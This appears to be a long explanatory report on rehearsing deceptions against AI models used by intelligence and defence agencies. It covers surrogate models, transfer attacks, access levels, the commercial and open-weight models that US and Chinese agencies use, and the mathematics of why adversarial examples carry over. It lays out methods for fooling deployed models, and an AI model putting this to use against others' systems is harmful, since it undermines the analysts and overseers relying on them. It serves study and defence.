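# Rehearsing deception against shared commercial and open-source AI models

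## What does it mean to rehearse a deception against a model?

Rehearsing a deception against a model means testing a forgery, decoy or camouflage on AI software that the deceiver controls before using it on an opponent whose software the deceiver cannot inspect. A model is a program that learned its task from examples. Its developers give it, say, a large set of labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights (millions or billions of internal numbers) until its answers mostly match the labels. Intelligence and defence agencies use models to process images, recordings and documents that their staff have no time to go through, and some of those models are closely related to ones that anyone can buy or download. The software and the people who turn this material into findings form an analytic pipeline.

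Rehearsing a deception against a model combines military deception, which is as old as war, with adversarial machine learning, the much younger study of attacks on models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the field's early results to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004.

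### The deceiver's old problem

The U.S. Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines military deception as action that deliberately misleads an opponent's decision makers into action or inaction that helps the deceiver. The target is therefore the commander who makes the decision. Reconnaissance aircraft, intelligence services and news media are only "conduits" to that commander, and anything that condenses or slants the information on its way is a "filter". By that definition, an analyst and a model that sorts satellite pictures are both filters.

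The deceiver sees almost none of this. He does not know which sensor detected his dummy tanks, how the analyst interpreted them, or whether the report reached the commander. He also often gets only one attempt. One of the manual's maxims is to save deception assets until the stakes are high, because using one may make it worthless afterwards. Britain controlled the German spy network on its soil and held those agents back for the Normandy landings.

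Instead of rehearsing, past deceivers relied on intelligence about the opponent's beliefs. Reconnaissance and intercepted messages told the Allies that Hitler and his senior advisers expected the invasion near Calais, so they used the cover plan to reinforce that expectation. ULTRA, the British tool for reading German codes, then showed that German troops were still in Norway, from which the Allies concluded that the deception had worked. Few deceivers have had a source that good. Some influenced the opponent directly. In early 1942, German stations jammed British radar at the same hour every day until the operators attributed the interference to the weather. Three German warships then escaped from Brest under cover of the jamming, which worked only because the British had misread it as harmless.

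### What changes when software reads first

In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) pointed out that deception had until then targeted humans. They added that an attacker can deceive a machine-learning system without breaking into it, using only the input he gives it. In one experiment they cite, rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system label it a mousetrap.

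Such systems come first in the pipeline because of the volume of material. In a RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from the U.S. Defense Department's AI systems. In their near-future scenario, people can look at only a small share of the sensor feeds, so software searches the feeds and people check what it flags. The opponent knows the software is in use.

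A model is a file that can be copied, unlike a human analyst, so a deceiver who obtains the same file, or a closely related one, can test a thousand variants of a camouflage scheme on it, keep the one that works, and expose none of the failures. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how little effort this can take when the copy is exact. A common image classifier labelled a photograph of the university's Healy Hall a castle, with 85.8 percent confidence. After many tiny changes to the pixels, which a person would hardly notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops, with 99.9 percent confidence. Lohn made many versions in one afternoon, and each took about a second to run. He compares his position to that of someone who has recovered a crashed spy drone and can design camouflage against its software.

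A deceiver can use the stand-in model both to design a deception and to test it. To design one, someone who holds the model's weights can calculate which small change to the input pushes the answer furthest in the wrong direction, apply it, and repeat. To test one, the deceiver shows the model the finished deception and notes the answer. Testing needs no mathematics and works just as well for a tarpaulin as for a computed pattern.

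Researchers have standard terms for this, and spam filtering illustrates most of them. The filter at the recipient's mail provider is the target model, which the attacker wants to fool and usually cannot inspect. (The Army's "deception target", by contrast, is always a person.) A filter that the spammer runs on his own computer is the surrogate model. If he words a message to get past his own filter and it also gets past the provider's, the attack has transferred. The transfer rate is the share of messages made on the surrogate that also fool the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that a team evaded Proofpoint's commercial email protection after training a shadow copy of it and studying the copy.

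An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it, like the doctored picture of Healy Hall. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that fool face-recognition systems. A wearer who only wants to avoid being recognised needs an untargeted attack, while one who wants to be identified as a particular colleague needs a targeted one. Targeted attacks are harder. Lohn expects that other classifiers would probably misclassify the doctored Healy Hall, but that it would be harder to make them all answer "triceratops" without having the model.

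### Hiding and showing

Since 2023, the Engels air base in Russia's Saratov region has shown both basic aims of deception, hiding real targets and presenting false ones. The Defense Post (2024) reported car tyres on the wings and fuselages of warplanes there. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said the tyres were meant to confuse software that looks for an aircraft's outline, and that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane under tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* also described silhouettes of bombers painted on the tarmac beside the real ones. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, thought painted jets of this sort were probably false targets for Ukrainian attack drones with simple cameras.

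The tyres are meant to make the software miss a real object (a missed detection), and the silhouettes are meant to make it report one that does not exist (a false detection). Moore gave no failure rates, and The War Zone did not report whether anyone tested the tyres on a model first, so Engels illustrates these aims but is not evidence of rehearsal.

In a pipeline like the one in the RAND scenario, analysts look only at the images the software flags. To hide a launcher, a deceiver therefore has to fool only the model. A fake launcher must fool the analyst as well, unless its purpose is to waste the analyst's time. Zhang and colleagues note that enough false alarms can swamp reviewers until they have to ignore the system.

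Some deceptions have to fool only machines, while others have to fool people as well. Doctored pixels are in the first group, and so in practice are tyres, since a person looking at the photograph sees a bomber with tyres on it. Forged documents, cloned voices and good decoys have to fool both, and software has made that harder in one respect. General David Allvin, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer do, because an opponent with advanced algorithms would discount it at once; a decoy now has to imitate the signature and daily routine of the real aircraft. Fake media has to get past detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made or altered a recording or an image. For all of these, a surrogate is useful for checking that the fake gets past the software, but fooling a human analyst depends on older skills.

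Hiding an object usually requires only an untargeted error, since any answer other than "bomber" will do, while showing one that isn't there requires a targeted error. Some cases are mixed. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, by a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation, imagines a pattern that hides military vehicles through a targeted error, by making a drone's software class them as civilian infrastructure. Still, the general rule suggests that computed tricks that fool only machines are better suited to hiding, and that a plain likeness will often work better for showing something that isn't there.

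### Five levels of access

How good a rehearsal can be depends on what the deceiver has obtained. The levels below run roughly from most to least.

At the highest level of access, the attacker has the target model's own weights, either because he stole or captured them or because the agency runs a published model unchanged. Attacks with this access are called white-box attacks, and the attacker rehearses them on the same software he later tries to deceive.

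The next is a public counterpart, either the public model from which the agency built its own or the public version of the same product. Few organisations now train large models from scratch. Instead, they take a foundation model, which a developer has trained on broad data for others to adapt to many tasks, and fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own specialised material. Many foundation models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that relying on such pre-trained models makes organisations more vulnerable to attack.

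At the next level down, the deceiver has no model related to the target but knows something about how its makers built it, such as its training data or design (architecture). He can then train a surrogate in a similar way.

At the next level down, the deceiver does not know the target's design but can submit inputs and see the answers, as any customer of a commercial service can. In a query-based attack, the deceiver learns from those answers. This access can be more useful than knowing the design, so the levels are not strictly ordered, and a deceiver may well have several kinds of access at once.

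At the lowest level of access, an attacker can only guess what the system does. Vassilev and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who may have query access, while the RAND study uses it for attackers who have no access.

The RAND team measured how much difference some of these steps make. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and attacked it five times with less knowledge each time, building a surrogate whenever they worked without the weights. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, called its clean accuracy, was 73 percent. Its accuracy under attack was as follows.

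| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Blind guessing among ten categories would score 10 percent, so even the least successful attacker in the table left the classifier close to useless. Losing all inside knowledge made his attack ten percentage points less effective. It would be a mistake to apply these figures to a real agency, because Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model and warn that results will vary from case to case. The errors were also untargeted, meaning any wrong label counted, and many of the experiments fed altered images straight into the software, which the study treats as a best case for the attacker. Later experiments on commercial products give a better idea of current transfer rates.

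The same RAND study concludes that attacks of this kind pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods of hiding often work better. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape (2025)* similarly argues that much academic work ignores operating conditions, and that an intruder who already has access to the network will often find an ordinary cyber attack on the AI system more practical. Evidence from crime supports both. Researchers who went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 adversarial examples, which the criminals had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

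This counts against the computed pattern much more than against rehearsal. A criminal can try a cropped logo on a surrogate in seconds, and a tank commander can do the same with a photograph of a net over a tank. The RAND study also left decoys for later work, so its conclusion covers only hiding.

### What a useful rehearsal needs

A rehearsal is useful if it predicts how the real deception will go. Four conditions must hold for it to do so, and the later sections test them in turn.

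The stand-in must make the same mistakes as the target. Two good classifiers can agree on every clear photograph of a bomber and still disagree when the bomber has tyres on its wings, so it is not enough that both do well on ordinary pictures.

The rehearsal inputs must resemble what the target will receive. A hobby drone's photograph of a camouflaged vehicle differs from a satellite image in angle, resolution and haze. Many pipelines also use more than photographs. The RAND scenario combines optical images with radar images and intercepted signals, and the deceiver learns nothing about the other two from a surrogate for the optical part. Small mismatches may matter little, at least in simple settings. When the RAND team blurred the no-knowledge surrogate's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

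The deceiver needs a way to deliver the deception. Changing the pixels of an opponent's satellite image requires access to the opponent's network, and as Zhang and colleagues remark, someone with that access could do far worse things. Without it, a deceiver trying to fool cameras and radar has to use paint, stickers and reflective surfaces, which must withstand weather and work at a distance. Agencies collect much of their text, audio and video from open sources, so a forger can publish a file and let the opponent collect it, although compression and cropping may change it on the way.

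Finally, the deceiver needs a feedback channel, meaning any observable event from which he can infer whether the target was fooled. Every test on the surrogate produces a result, but it shows only whether the surrogate was fooled. Ordinary fraudsters can more easily get feedback from the target itself. In the second half of 2020, the American identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A person who fails such a check generally finds out immediately and can try again with a better mask. An intelligence agency does not tell a forger that it has rejected his forgery, and it may even continue to act as if it believed him.

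## Which models do intelligence agencies share with everyone else?

A surrogate's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the opponent's model, so a deceiver first has to find out which model the opponent uses. Some of this information is public for the United States. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys general-purpose AI from the same companies that sell chatbots to everyone else and announces the larger deals in press releases.

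How much this helps a deceiver depends on what the department uses the model for. A chatbot that helps a clerk fill in travel forms will never process a forged satellite image, but a model that sorts captured documents or drone pictures might. There is much less public information about models of the second kind.

### Office work

The department's portal for commercial chatbots, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, and officials said that other companies' models would follow soon. OpenAI signed up in February 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*), but its military version of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Mil, did not go live until 31 August, together with a version of xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By then, 1.7 million of the department's more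 than three million staff had used the portal (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*).

The department grades networks by "Impact Level", or how sensitive the data on them may be. All three companies' models on GenAI.mil are cleared for Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Officials intend ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok for jobs such as market research by procurement staff.

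Some units build their own tools on the portal and on neighbouring systems. In November 2026, MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* described a Pentagon task force whose software cut one cyber job at Fort Campbell from 100 hours to 15. For the football World Cup, the same task force built a tool that cut the time needed to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Officials used these reports to respond to events on the ground, so the tool comes close to intelligence work, unlike most known uses of GenAI.mil.

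### Collected intelligence

Anthropic's Claude was used for intelligence work before its rivals' models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude under that programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. Claude also ran inside software from Palantir, a data-analysis company approved for classified work. The other three companies' models were not yet on classified systems.

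That month the Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. It is unclear from the phrase whether a model analyzed images of launchers, a task camouflage could disrupt, or only sorted lists of sites that analysts had already confirmed.

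Intelligence agencies use language models for similar work. *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 law-journal article by Feldman, describes analysts using them in classified settings to go through raw collection, draft reports and look for patterns in very large datasets. Feldman also gives an example of a model built from a publicly available one, Defense Llama, which the data company Scale AI made by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama on military doctrine, the law of war and intelligence-community guides. It now runs on some classified U.S. networks.

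Suppliers can also change abruptly. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use AI products for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in late August that this was illegal. Between the order and the ruling, reports appeared that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that the public could not yet buy. For about six months, a deceiver who had rehearsed only on the public Claude could not have known whether his target still used it.

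### Eight companies on the secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies are Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Level 6 holds secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists data synthesis and "situational understanding" among the purposes, and a deceiver would want to fool the software that does those jobs.

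The eight companies may not supply eight different models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on CNBC that the group included open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. An infrastructure company can contribute the data centres that run another company's model. Oracle, for example, operates ten cloud regions for the U.S. government, some for top-secret work. The open-source suppliers are probably NVIDIA and Reflection, a start-up that NVIDIA backs. Michael called open source a new effort for the department. It should interest a deceiver most, because he can download an open-weight model himself.

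The agreements were less complete than the announcement suggested. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details, and the department gave no dates or sums. In July, the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office addressed how the department tells Congress and the public what it does with the tools.

In September, Biddle reported that the prototypes the four companies agreed to build in 2025 had become the basis of tools now running on classified networks. The report drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept had obtained by suing. The only contract they included for that deployment was OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others. In October, ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* mentioned that the department was also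 looking for AI tools to track space and missile threats using several sources, including classified intelligence reports.

### Top-secret networks and the June memorandum

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it released the model in April 2026, because Mythos finds software flaws unusually well. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, then set up a task force across the two organisations, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico. The task force assesses how commercial models can run safely on "high-side" networks, the most highly classified ones. Mythos's hacking ability prompted this work, so the task force is only weak evidence that the NSA will let commercial models interpret intercepted messages.

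Neither organisation appears to have published the task force's conclusions, but the NSA has continued in the same direction. In August its deputy director talked about access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September the press reported that the agency would reorganise, with a mission centre for AI, starting in October and finishing in January 2027.

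President Trump ordered the whole intelligence community to buy AI faster and work more with commercial companies in a national security memorandum of 5 June. The CIA, for instance, then opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The memorandum also provided for a test range for national security AI, with a first roadmap due in early September. The range depends on money from Congress (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*), and the government does not appear to have published the roadmap.

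### Models that read secrets and models that learn from them

So far, the commercial language models on classified networks have mostly processed secret data without being trained on it. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies such as OpenAI or xAI train military versions of their models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review and an unnamed defence official. The training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance.

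This plan matters most for rehearsal because training changes the weights, so a deceiver with the public version would have a related model rather than a copy of the target. But the Pentagon intends to begin with unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery, which a deceiver can also buy. The department does not appear to have announced since then that classified training has started.

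Privacy rules discourage agencies from doing such training themselves. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the eighteen U.S. intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on foundation models. Under it, buying a commercial model does not count as "collecting" the personal data in its training set. But if an agency trains the model further on data that its privacy rules cover, such as information about Americans, the usual rules on querying, keeping and sharing that information apply. Feldman argues that these rules suit databases and make no sense for weights, in which nobody can look up or delete a single record. He expects cautious agencies to give up on training their own models and rely on general commercial ones.

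This is Feldman's prediction, and he wants the rules changed. The difficulty should also be smaller for radar images of foreign tanks, which contain little information about Americans. Where he is right, though, privacy law keeps the agencies' models similar to the public ones. An agency can still let a commercial model search a database of the agency's documents when it answers, but this leaves the model's weights unchanged.

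### Outside the United States

Other governments buy from some of the same suppliers. Poulson, who writes a newsletter on such contracts, reported that Anthropic had worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence, as well as the CIA, since at least late 2023. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven, the toolkit through which the U.S. military was using Claude. Outsiders cannot tell from the purchase which language model, if any, NATO's version uses.

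In the best-known Chinese case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model, into a tool called ChatBIT. They meant it to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had little means of enforcing this once the model was public. The report relied on an academic paper and did not show that any unit used ChatBIT. In October 2025 Reuters found from research papers, patents and procurement records that Chinese military bodies were asking for products based on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model family.

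American planners can therefore rehearse deception against China, just as Chinese planners can against the United States. Anyone who wants to fool software built on DeepSeek can download DeepSeek's weights and practise on them. The two sides may even use some of the same models. Ondrejka points out that the best freely downloadable models increasingly come from China. When Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in of its servers in July 2026, the safety filters of the commercial services it tried blocked the work, so its staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

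### What the supplier's name does not reveal

Foreign readers study the American announcements. In June 2026 a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of U.S. military AI that begins with the 1 May release, the eight companies and the two network levels. The release names no model. The table below shows, for each part of a pipeline, what an outsider can often learn from notices, product documentation and the press, and what an agency can usually keep secret.

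| Part of the pipeline | Often public | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Company, contract ceiling, network level | Which company's model does which task |
| Model | Product family, documentation, weights if open | Version in use |
| Further training | That a special version exists; public datasets of a similar kind | The agency's own data and the resulting weights |
| Instructions and attached documents | General purpose of the tool | Wording, and what the model can search |
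| Preparation of inputs | Types of sensor and file | Cropping, resizing, filtering |
| Threshold | Seldom anything | Score at which the software flags an item |
| Human review | That analysts check results | How many they check, and against what |

Some public datasets come from the agencies themselves. In 2018 the Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, released xView, a large collection of labelled overhead images. Outsiders can train a surrogate model on it, although they don't know whether any current system was trained on the same images.

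The hidden column matters because different models can share a name. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government as custom variants of the public products. Outsiders don't know how extensive the customisation is. Each variant could have its own trained weights, or it could be the ordinary model running on a separate server with different instructions.

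The Intercept's documents show that the Pentagon has at least asked for a different model. An updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract contains a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both call the document a draft, and that OpenAI says it rejected the language. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The documents therefore don't establish what OpenAI agreed to supply. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely.

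Each hidden item can make a rehearsal misleading. A deceiver might paint a bomber so that a public model's confidence score for "aircraft" drops from 90 percent to 45. The agency's software would miss the bomber if it flags everything above 50 percent, but would still send the image to an analyst if the threshold is 30. The deceiver cannot tell which threshold applies. Similarly, the public version of ChatGPT may classify a forged order as genuine, while the agency's version compares the order with a file of real ones and flags the letterhead as out of date.

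Despite these differences, the public version can still be useful to a deceiver. Models with a common parent often make the same mistakes, and a change that makes a model refuse fewer requests may not affect how it interprets a photograph. How much protection custom training gives has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from who supplied the model.

### For and against common suppliers

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to buy the same models as everyone else. Before the current wave of contracts, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that leading companies had spent tens of billions of dollars developing and running their models. An agency that trained its own model from scratch would spend a great deal and would probably get a weaker model, and get it later. If the agency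 has more material than its staff can read, a weaker model would also mean missing more intelligence.

CSIS also argues for open-weight models on the grounds that any qualified contractor can maintain and retrain a model if the department holds its weights, whereas only the developer can do this for a closed one. The U.S. Army faced the same issue with hardware, and once turned down a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper in favour of a supplier that handed over the technical data needed for maintenance. An agency can also run an open model on its own machines without certifying an outside developer. Ondrejka argues that classified and disconnected networks need such models, though his company sells planning software to military commands and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules he proposes.

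Public models also get far more testing than a secret one could. Thousands of researchers and customers try them, and many publish the faults they find.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Mind the Gap*. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. They argue that a military system built on a commercial model inherits that model's weaknesses, and that adversaries can access the commercial model whether it is open or closed. They cite research as showing that attackers can always construct inputs that work against all existing foundation models, and infer that such inputs could get past any fine-tuning the military adds. "Always" and "all" are too strong, since attacks that transfer well to one model can fail on another, and the paper reports no test on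 a military system. The basic concern remains even if attacks don't always transfer, because a deceiver who finds a reliable flaw in a model that ten agencies build on may be able to exploit it in all ten pipelines.

Khlaaf and colleagues also object that no one can trace all the data and human labour behind a commercial model, so a buyer cannot rule out tampering during training. They suggest that governments consider military-only models, but concede that these would also be inaccurate and that an adversary who could observe the models' answers could still extract information from them.

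The argument from wide testing also has a weakness, because deceivers read the same published faults. An agency benefits from publication only if it repairs its systems, or starts watching them, before an adversary can use the flaw. In October 2026 the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The CDAO was not fully open about its checks before purchase either. When DefenseScoop asked how it had vetted the four companies' models before the 2025 awards, an official replied with a general description of the contracts.

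The Pentagon has signed up several AI companies to avoid depending on one. This protects it from a supplier that raises prices or, like Anthropic, insists on terms the department rejects, but much less from a forged document. A GenAI.mil user who runs the document through Gemini gets only Gemini's assessment. The other two models on the portal help only if someone runs the document through them as well and looks into any disagreement.

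## Why does an input that fools one model often fool another?

Running a suspect document through a second model helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and often they don't. Researchers noticed these shared mistakes almost as soon as they found that tiny changes to a picture could fool neural networks, and later work has found them in language models too.

### The first reports

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. For one network, they computed the smallest change to each test image that would make that network misread the digit. The other network misread only 5.9 percent of the altered images, compared with 2.4 percent when they added random noise of similar strength. They then kept the pattern of each change but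 raised its average size from 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The other network now misread 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for equally strong noise. Both networks evidently reacted to the same patterns, but the smallest change that fools one network is unlikely to fool another.

Three years later, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested for the same effect across different kinds of machine learning, and included attacks on classifiers that Amazon and Google hosted for customers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that these attacks worked, using surrogate models trained on the services' answers.

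### How one step can cross two boundaries

Suppose a classifier gives each picture a numerical score and answers "aircraft" if the score is above zero and "not aircraft" otherwise. The pictures that score exactly zero form its decision boundary, and a picture's margin is how far its score is from zero. A picture is a list of pixel values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each value. Altering the picture moves the point. A deceiver who wants to hide an aircraft looks for a short move that takes the point across the boundary.

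The deceiver uses a gradient to decide how to change the pixels. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives how much the score would rise if that value rose slightly. The score rises fastest in the direction of the gradient and falls fastest in the opposite direction. Without the target's weights, the deceiver has to use the surrogate's gradient, and his step also lowers the target's score if the target's gradient points in a similar direction.

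A linear model makes this exact. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Its gradient is the same for every picture and consists simply of the weights. Call the surrogate's weights w_S and the target's w_T. If the deceiver moves a picture a distance e directly against w_S, the target's score falls by

e × |w_T| × cos θ

Here |w_T| is the length of the target's weight vector, which measures how strongly its score reacts to changes in the input, and θ is the angle between the two models' weight vectors. The value of cos θ is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

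Suppose the picture has a margin of 1.0 on the target, |w_T| is 2, and the deceiver is limited to a step of 0.8. The margin can fall by at most 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. He needs it to fall by more than 1.0, so the cosine must exceed 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625.

| cos θ | Angle | Fall in target's score at e = 0.8 | Target's answer | Step that would just reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 1.60 | Flips | 0.50 |
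| 0.7 | 46° | 1.12 | Flips | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.80 | Unchanged | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.16 | Unchanged | 5.00 |

The last column shows that a longer step can make up for a poor surrogate. If the surrogate has the same margin and sensitivity as the target, a step of 0.5 is enough to fool the surrogate, and any extra length helps compensate for the angle. The digit experiment showed the same pattern, as the smallest change that fooled the surrogate hardly transferred, but a stronger one did.

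The formula also explains why the changes can be invisible. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), if every pixel value changes by up to ε in the direction that hurts the score, and the weights have average size m across n pixel values, the score moves by up to ε × m × n. A small photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise lacks this effect because its effects on individual pixels mostly cancel out in the score. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with any given gradient.

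### Three explanations of transfer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples carry over between models with different designs and training sets because neural networks behave much like linear models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made this idea measurable by replacing the score with the loss, a number for how wrong the model is, and the fixed weights with the gradient at the input. The rise in the target's loss is then approximately e times the size of the target's gradient times the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The cosine is 1 when the attacker uses the target's own weights, so under this approximation no surrogate can do better than a white-box attack.

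Researchers tested attacks built on surrogate models, using pairs of handwritten digits and Android malware and several kinds of model. The better the surrogate's gradients lined up with the target's, the closer the attack came to matching a white-box attack. Simple, smooth surrogates worked best on average. Their gradients varied less when the researchers retrained them on a different sample of the data, so an attack was less likely to exploit a quirk of one training run. Among targets of the same type, complex models were easier to fool. A deceiver can choose a simple, smooth surrogate, but he cannot measure how well its gradients line up with the target's, because that requires the target's gradient.

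In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the perpendicular directions in which an image could be changed to fool a model. For a simple digit-reading network they found about 44 directions per image, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, the type that dominated image recognition at the time. About 15 directions fooled the first network, and two of those also fooled the second.

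In one study, images were on average 1.64 units from the surrogate model's decision boundary in an adversarial direction, and the target model's boundary was only 0.32 units from the surrogate's. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63 units. An attacker allowed to change an image by up to 5 units could still easily cross both.

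In one of their experiments, they shifted each handwritten 3 towards the average 7 and each 7 towards the average 3, leaving a faint trace of the other digit that would not mislead a person. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 percent for a linear model, from 99.3 to 43 percent for a neural network, and from 99.9 to 76 percent for a convolutional network. Because no surrogate model was used to design the change, some of the shared weakness must come from the data.

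*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains this transfer by properties of the data. It defines a feature as any number computed from an image, such as a score for how furry it looks. A feature f is useful if it tends to point to the correct label, meaning that y × f(x) is positive on average, where x is the image and y is its label, +1 or −1. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model picks up fragile features as readily as robust ones.

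"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment showing that fragile features carry real information. The researchers altered ordinary images slightly so that a standard model put each in a wrong category, then relabelled the images with that category. To a person, the photographs would look plainly mislabelled. In the stricter version, every image of a given category got the same wrong label, so the features a person would recognise were consistently paired with the wrong answer. New models trained only on these images were then tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent, and 64.4 percent on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Training on the original images gave 95.3 and 96.6 percent.

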